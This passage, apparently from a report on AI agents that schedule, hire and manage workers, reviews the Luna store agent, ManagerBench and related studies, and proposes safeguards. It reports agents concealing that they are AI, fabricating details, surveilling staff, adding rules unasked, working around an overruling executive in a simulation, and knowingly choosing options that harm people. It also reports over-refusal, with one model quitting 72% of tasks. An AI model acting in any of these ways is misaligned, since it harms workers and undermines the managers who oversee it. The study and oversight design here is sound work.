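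Business groups in New South Wales objected that the state's definition was wide enough to cover everyday office software, and that inspections could expose confidential information. The first objection has some force, since few people would want safety inspections to cover tools such as shared calendars. The second is easier to address because an inspector checking whether a system causes short rests needs its settings, its limits and a sample of its output, but seldom its source code. The inspector can also examine this material under a duty of confidentiality.

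There is hardly any evidence yet on whether the new laws reduce harm, because their main provisions are recent or still to come. An early reason for concern comes from New York City, which since 2023 has required employers to publish bias audits of automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring and promotion. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, but the law lets employers decide for themselves whether their software is covered, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions.

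California's test for human involvement leaves a similar choice to the employer. An inspector could check the answer with very little data by asking for the last 100 proposals and counting how many the reviewers refused. If 5% of the proposals were wrong and a reviewer caught half of the errors, she would refuse none of the 100 only about 8% of the time:

$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.5)^{100} \approx 0.08.$$

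If a firm has no refusals in several such samples, either its software is very good or its reviewers aren't really checking the decisions. The inspector can find out which by examining a few of the decisions herself and talking to the workers they affected.

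## Giving workforce decisions to AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act through other software. In 2026 a few agents began to hire and manage people. An agent's actions are more varied than those of a scheduling program, which only proposes schedules. An inspector who samples an agent's last 100 actions might find emails to staff, a job advertisement and a new rule in the staff handbook.

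### How an agent differs from a scheduler

Scheduling software uses only the data somebody has entered, such as a tick beside Sunday on an availability form. An AI agent can also read a mother's message about Sunday childcare and ask whether a Tuesday shift would suit her better.

An agent can also recognize harms that nobody listed. Suppose a pregnant worker has to unload a delivery on the hottest afternoon of July. A scheduling program with no rule about heat will treat this like any other shift. A language model can flag the risk because its training text covers both heat and pregnancy, but it may still leave the shift unchanged.

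An AI agent's goal is also given in words, which makes its trade-offs harder to predict. A scheduler that counts a cancelled shift as an 80-dollar cost won't cancel one to save 72 dollars. The instruction "Keep labour costs down but be fair" contains no such number, and an agent may decide the same case differently if someone rewords the instruction.

Agents can also take many more kinds of action than scheduling software. Assigning 40 workers to 20 shifts involves 800 yes-or-no choices, which gives $2^{800}$ possible schedules, and a rule against cancelling published shifts covers all of them. An agent under the same rule could email a worker to ask if she would mind staying home on Friday, then record the change as voluntary. Rules about schedules don't forbid that email, so the firm also has to limit which programs the agent can use.

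### Agents that hire and manage staff

The best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a startup that lets AI agents run real businesses to find out how the agents fail. It leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff.

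The AI agent Luna posted the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. Its stated reason was that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants before they even read the role". Workers can't ask for higher pay to put up with an AI manager if they don't know they will have one.

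The day after opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. Moneywise reports that Luna updated the employee handbook after security footage showed an employee on a phone during a quiet period. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) classifies Luna's false statements and surveillance of workers as harms that have already happened. When two customers visited the store in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty couldn't serve them because nobody had authorized staff to accept payment.

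*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, reported the first time Luna dismissed a worker. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, once delaying the shop's opening by 68 minutes. Luna's own handbook provided for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days, and possible dismissal if they continued. But Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the others pass, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarizing an article in The Decoder.

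People at Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after further prompting. People reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

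The case shows little about what an agent would do unprompted. Asking whether someone is "really the right fit" suggests an answer, and so does asking again after a milder answer. Andon Labs could test this by giving Luna the same record twice, once with a neutral question and once with a question that leans towards a warning.

Lukas Petersson, the company's co-founder, said a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. That is plausible, but uneven enforcement also harms workers. Luna had given warnings and arranged extra training for months without following through on the warnings, so the worker could reasonably have concluded that lateness was tolerated.

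The workers' main protection was that Andon Labs, not Luna, employed them, with guaranteed pay and full legal rights. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." An ordinary employer that used an agent to save money would have less reason to keep such guarantees. Internetua (2026), a Ukrainian site relaying TIME's report, reports that the shop had lost nearly $40,000 after five months. It also quotes Felix Carson, a staff member, who called the arrangement nauseating but needed the job.

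Andon Labs also gave an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). When the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers without human help. These businesses are far too small to show how often agents harm workers, as the San Francisco shop had only two full-time employees.

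Agents may also be vulnerable to persuasion. Anthropic reports that in an earlier experiment, where an agent ran a shop in the company's lunchroom, staff talked it into selling metal cubes at a substantial loss. A scheduling agent with the same weakness would tend to give the best shifts to whoever argues hardest.

Managers also consult chatbots about dismissals without formally delegating the decision. Fortune (2025) found that few companies had given their staff coherent training or guidelines on using these tools. A manager who has already made up her mind can phrase the question to get the answer she wants, then cite it as a second opinion.

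### What ManagerBench measured

*MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models would harm people to reach a business goal. The benchmark has 2,440 scenarios, each with a goal, a measure of success and two options. In 1,428 of them, one option achieves the goal but harms people, and the safe option performs worse. In a farming example, the option that meets the harvest target causes minor injuries to workers. Other scenarios involve job losses, illness, anxiety or eviction.

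The remaining 1,012 scenarios are a control set, in which the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture. A model that refuses to scratch a table even when an important goal requires it is too cautious to be useful. Without this set, a model that avoided every option with a downside would look perfectly safe.

Simhi and colleagues combined the two results using a harmonic mean, which is low if either result is low. For GPT-4o, which avoided harming people in 44.05% of cases and met its goal in 97.33% of control cases, the score is

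$$\frac{2 \times 44.05 \times 97.33}{44.05 + 97.33} \approx 61.$$

They then repeated the test with an added instruction to achieve the goal because "Nothing else matters". The last column shows how often each model still avoided harming people.

| Model | Avoided harming people | Met goal in control set | Combined score | Avoided harm under added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 13 | 1% |
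| Qwen-3-32B | 21% | 97% | 34 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 67 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 61 | 9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 59 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 23 | 90% |

The combined score is a poor measure of how often a model harms people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 have nearly the same score, but GPT-4o failed to choose the safe option in 56% of the human cases and GPT-5 in 13%. Claude Sonnet 4 was the safest for people, but it met its goal in so few control cases that a firm might replace it or instruct it to give more weight to results. Such an instruction can be risky. Under a similar instruction, Gemini went from avoiding harm in most cases to almost never avoiding it (last column).

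GPT-4o, Gemini and the Qwen models chose the harmful option more often when the business gain was 50% than when it was 10%, as if they were weighing the harm against the gain. The size of the gain hardly affected the choices of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which is closer to treating harm as a limit. All the models chose the harmful option less often when it affected 15% of people instead of 5%.

### Recognizing a harm and choosing it anyway

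Models that chose the harmful option usually also rated it as more harmful. Simhi and colleagues asked people and models to compare how harmful the options were, on a scale where 1 meant that the goal-achieving option was much worse and 4 meant no difference. People averaged 2.1 for the scenarios that harmed humans. Qwen-3-8B averaged 1.1, rating the harm as more serious than people did, yet avoided it in only 7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the mildest average rating, 3.0, and avoided harm most often.

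Simhi and colleagues conclude that the models understood the harm but ranked it below the goal. Similarly, Amazon's leaders knew what their injury researchers had found and still refused most of the researchers' proposals. But agreeing that one option is more harmful doesn't require rejecting it, since a manager might knowingly accept a small risk of minor injuries for a large gain. The 25 people who helped validate the scenarios rated them for harm and realism but did not choose between the options, so the models' scores can't show whether they were harsher than human managers.

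The benchmark's biggest limitation is that it forces the model to choose. A real manager can ask for volunteers, delay a delivery or phone the owner. Simhi and colleagues counted any refusal to choose as a wrong answer, so a model that referred the case to a person would have scored the same as one that harmed the workers. Many scenarios also gave the model a reason to preserve itself, such as avoiding shutdown, which a scheduling agent's instructions might not mention.

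These models date from 2024 and 2025 and have since been replaced. A 2026 result concerns an actual workforce decision, the lateness case. According to The Star, Andon Labs replayed it with other leading models and reported that the most advanced would also have dismissed the worker, while weaker ones were more hesitant. Petersson warned that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and pursue goals. The result is consistent with that warning, but stronger models may simply be better at applying a written policy to 17 late arrivals. A harder test would use a worker whose lateness began when her child fell ill.

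A firm can run ManagerBench's public scenarios on the model it plans to use. It should add "refer to a manager" as a third option and count how often the model chooses it.

### How people give instructions to machines

People may also be more willing to have an agent act dishonestly when they don't have to spell out the method. Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid participants according to the die rolls they reported, so they could earn more by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were honest. When they could set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% were honest.

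A manager who would never tell an agent to cancel a new mother's shifts might still tell it to cut labour costs by 8%. If her shifts are the cheapest to cancel, the agent will cancel them without the manager having to ask.

In other experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language. They did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to, but language models were far more likely than human agents to follow instructions to cheat fully. Specific prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. Participants were lying for small sums and not harming colleagues, so the studies support concern about workforce decisions but do not show how large the problem would be.

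In *Blame the machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) found a weaker pattern when they asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany whether they would delegate promotion or dismissal decisions to an algorithm. Participants were somewhat more willing to delegate dismissals, but this depended heavily on whether they had been able to test the algorithm first. Overall, distrust of algorithms outweighed the wish to avoid blame. The decisions were hypothetical, and people may most want someone else to decide when they have to dismiss a real colleague.

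### When an agent should stop or ask

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested whether agents would quit when a task looked risky. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with bank accounts, smart locks and the like, and the instructions left out something important. One version of the prompt offered no way to quit, a second allowed the agent to quit, and a third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

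Giving the agent the option to quit raised safety scores by an average of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Requiring it to quit in specified situations raised them by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by an average of only 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, but it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5's score rose from 1.8 to 2.1, and it quit 12%. Several older open models hardly responded to the instruction.

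The small loss of helpfulness is only somewhat reassuring. Most models scored about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall, and another language model did the scoring.

On ManagerBench, which sets out both options for the model, Claude Sonnet 4 avoided harm more than twice as often as GPT-4o. But in the simulated tasks with no way to quit, the two models had almost the same safety score, 1.0 and 0.9. An agent can reliably choose the safer of two described options and still cause harm by acting on an assumption it never checked, such as which of two employees named Maria asked for Friday off.

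Referring too many decisions to people also wastes managers' time. If a shop makes 60 schedule changes a week and each referral takes a manager ten minutes, an agent that refers 72% of them takes up more than seven hours of her week, while one that refers 12% takes up a little over an hour. Ordinary schedule changes are less dangerous than the test tasks, so the actual referral rates should be lower.

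Stopping can also harm workers. An agent that stops halfway through writing the rota on Thursday night leaves people unsure whether they work on Friday. The firm needs a fallback, and the simplest is to keep the last published schedule until a person decides.

Luna had the opposite problem and failed to raise the late arrivals. An instruction to stop when something looks wrong works only if the agent notices. An ordinary program should trigger the referral for events that software can count, such as three late arrivals or a large cut in someone's hours.

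The firm must also decide what happens after a manager overrules the agent. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes an Anthropic simulation in which Claude reported that a new AI model appeared to have failed a safety test. A simulated chief executive reviewed the evidence and rejected the concern. Claude then helped an employee challenge the apparent cover-up and coached her on whistleblowing. Anthropic said the results showed "clear misaligned behaviour".

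An agent that works around a manager over a real safety hazard, which some workers might welcome, could also do so over an imagined one. It is better for the agent to record its objection where workers' representatives can read it, then leave the decision to people. The firm has to set up this channel in advance, since an agent can't be the only safeguard against managers who ignore safety.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

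Asking an agent why it acted is easy, and the answer is often persuasive. In an interview with NBC, Luna explained why the shop stocked a particular tea, but the shop does not sell tea. Minutes later, Luna admitted by email that it tended towards "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". The admission may be accurate, but it came from the same system as the story about the tea, and only a check of the shop's stock could show which was true.

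In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' judgments about responsibility matched their behaviour. They paired 800 agents, all running Llama 3.3, in a game about searching for food. Each agent chose one of nine locations. Going further brought more food but a greater risk from a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner.

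In an earlier study of people playing the same game, those who gave more weight to their partner's results were also less inclined to claim credit for success while avoiding blame for failure. The correlation was only −0.25, so even people's judgments about responsibility were a weak guide to their behaviour. Among the agents it was −0.15, and it nearly disappeared when Okada and colleagues adjusted for how far apart the partners' choices were. They warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight. Their study used one model, now old, and a game very unlike a workplace, but ManagerBench similarly found that a model can correctly describe a harm when asked and then choose it.

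A manager reviewing a cancelled shift should look at the record of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it sent. The agent's explanation can suggest where to look. The record should also include the agent's exact instructions, because in the food game a short personality description moved an agent's average choice from location 3.1 to location 7.2.

### A specification for a 40-person shop

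Suppose a shop pays 40 hourly staff 18 dollars an hour and wants an agent to run its schedule. The safest design leaves the arithmetic to an ordinary optimizer. The agent reads staff messages, turns them into inputs for the optimizer and drafts replies. A separate program checks every schedule before it goes out. The optimizer's objective is to

$$\text{minimize} \quad \text{wages} \;+\; \text{payments and charges for harm} \;+\; 44\,u,$$

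where $u$ is the number of staff-hours by which the schedule falls short of the forecast. The 44 dollars is the margin on 125 dollars of sales, the amount that Gap's stores sold per labour hour, if the shop keeps 35 cents of each dollar. This is an average, so the shop should use a lower figure for quiet hours. Treating coverage as a penalty also means that the optimizer can still find a schedule when someone is ill.

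In the tables below, "workplace" means research, a law or a legal case about people at work supports the item, though not necessarily its exact number. "Analogy" means the support comes from tests of AI, from a different kind of system, or from reasoning alone.

| Event | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The shop cancels or shortens a published shift | Full pay for the lost hours, plus an internal charge of 20 dollars | Workplace: workers who lose shifts report more distress, and half pay has not clearly reduced cancellations |
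| The shop adds or extends a shift with less than a week's notice | Volunteers only, at time and a half | Workplace: at Gap, colleagues took few late shifts at normal pay |
| A worker gets 10 to 11 hours between shifts | 100 dollars to the worker | Workplace: New York City charges this amount, and closing-then-opening shifts fell under such laws |
| A worker's weekly hours differ from her usual hours | Internal charge of 5 dollars per hour of difference | Workplace: larger swings go with more distress |

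On a quiet Friday, cancelling a four-hour shift saves 72 dollars in wages but costs 92 dollars in pay and charges, so the optimizer keeps the shift. If someone calls in sick for a busy four-hour shift, leaving it unfilled costs 176 dollars and paying a volunteer costs 108 dollars, so the agent offers the shift to volunteers.

The next table lists what the agent may not do, what it must refer to a person, and what the shop must record. The person who decides should have the time and authority to refuse, and the shop shouldn't judge her on labour costs.

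| Part | Requirement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | At least ten hours between shifts, whatever the saving | Workplace: research on sleep and fatigue |
| Limit | Schedules published two weeks ahead | Workplace: fair workweek laws increased notice, and Seattle's workers slept better |
| Limit | Illness, leave and childcare never lower a worker's priority for shifts | Workplace: the ruling against Deliveroo |
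| Limit | A separate program blocks any schedule that breaks a limit | Analogy: Luna lost track of its own policy, but nobody has tested this remedy |
| Limit | The agent has no access to cameras, the handbook, hiring or dismissal | Analogy: Luna used all but the last directly |
| Refer | Every warning or dismissal, with the full record and a neutral question | Workplace: the rulings on Uber's drivers |
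| Refer | Any change that costs a worker over a tenth of her monthly hours | Analogy |
| Refer | Any likely harm that has no price or limit, such as heat during pregnancy | Analogy: tests of agents told when to quit |
| Refer | Any conflict between limits | Workplace: the Japanese water utility's system flags these |
| Refer | If nobody answers, the published schedule stands | Analogy |
| Record | Workers confirm voluntary changes on their own phones, with the time | Workplace: Seattle's inspectors often lacked this evidence |
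| Record | Model version, instructions, messages read, tools used and the person's decision | Analogy: self-reports are unreliable |

The model version matters because the shop can change the model behind its manager, Luna, without the staff noticing. The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 as the model behind Luna at the time of the dismissal, while The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December Luna ran on Claude Fable 5.2, according to a photograph caption in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*. If the public and the press can't tell which model recommended a dismissal, a worker who wants to challenge it will also struggle to find out.

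Before the agent handles real shifts, the shop should run these tests:

| Test before use | Basis |
|---|---|
| Schedule past weeks again and compare cancellations, short rests and uncovered hours with the managers' schedules | Workplace: the Italian supermarket study did this |
| Present 200 conflicts between savings and workers, and 200 between savings and replaceable goods, with referral as an option | Analogy: ManagerBench |
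| Repeat them with "hit the budget, nothing else matters" added | Analogy: ManagerBench |
| Ask about the same worker in neutral and leading words | Analogy: the prompts given to Luna |
| Have staff try to talk the agent into better shifts | Analogy: Anthropic's lunchroom shop |
| Use the agent in randomly chosen departments first, and survey everyone's sleep | Workplace: the Gap trial randomized stores |

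If the agent handles 200 test conflicts without one harmful choice, its true rate of harmful choices could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At 60 changes a week, that would allow up to 46 harmful changes a year, and more if the test cases are easier than real ones. The shop would need more than 9,000 cases without a harmful choice to show that the rate is below one a year. The rest limit therefore belongs in a separate program, which can check every schedule. The shop should also repeat the tests whenever the model or the instructions change.

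After the launch, it should watch for five signs of failure:

| Sign | What it may mean | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More changes recorded as voluntary | The agent is pressing workers to give up pay | Workplace: managers have mislabelled changes to avoid paying |
| Fewer published hours and more late additions | Harm has moved to something no limit covers | Workplace: truck drivers sped up when firms enforced their hours |
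| Sleep or distress getting worse in the anonymous survey | The prices or limits are too weak | Workplace: the Shift Project's surveys |
| A manager who approves every referral for months | Review has become a formality | Analogy: experiments with recruiters |
| Messages or rules that nobody asked for | The agent has found a route the shop didn't foresee | Analogy: Luna's handbook change |

If any of these appears, a manager should take over the schedule until someone finds the cause. To make sure she still knows how, the shop should have her write a week's schedule by hand every couple of months.
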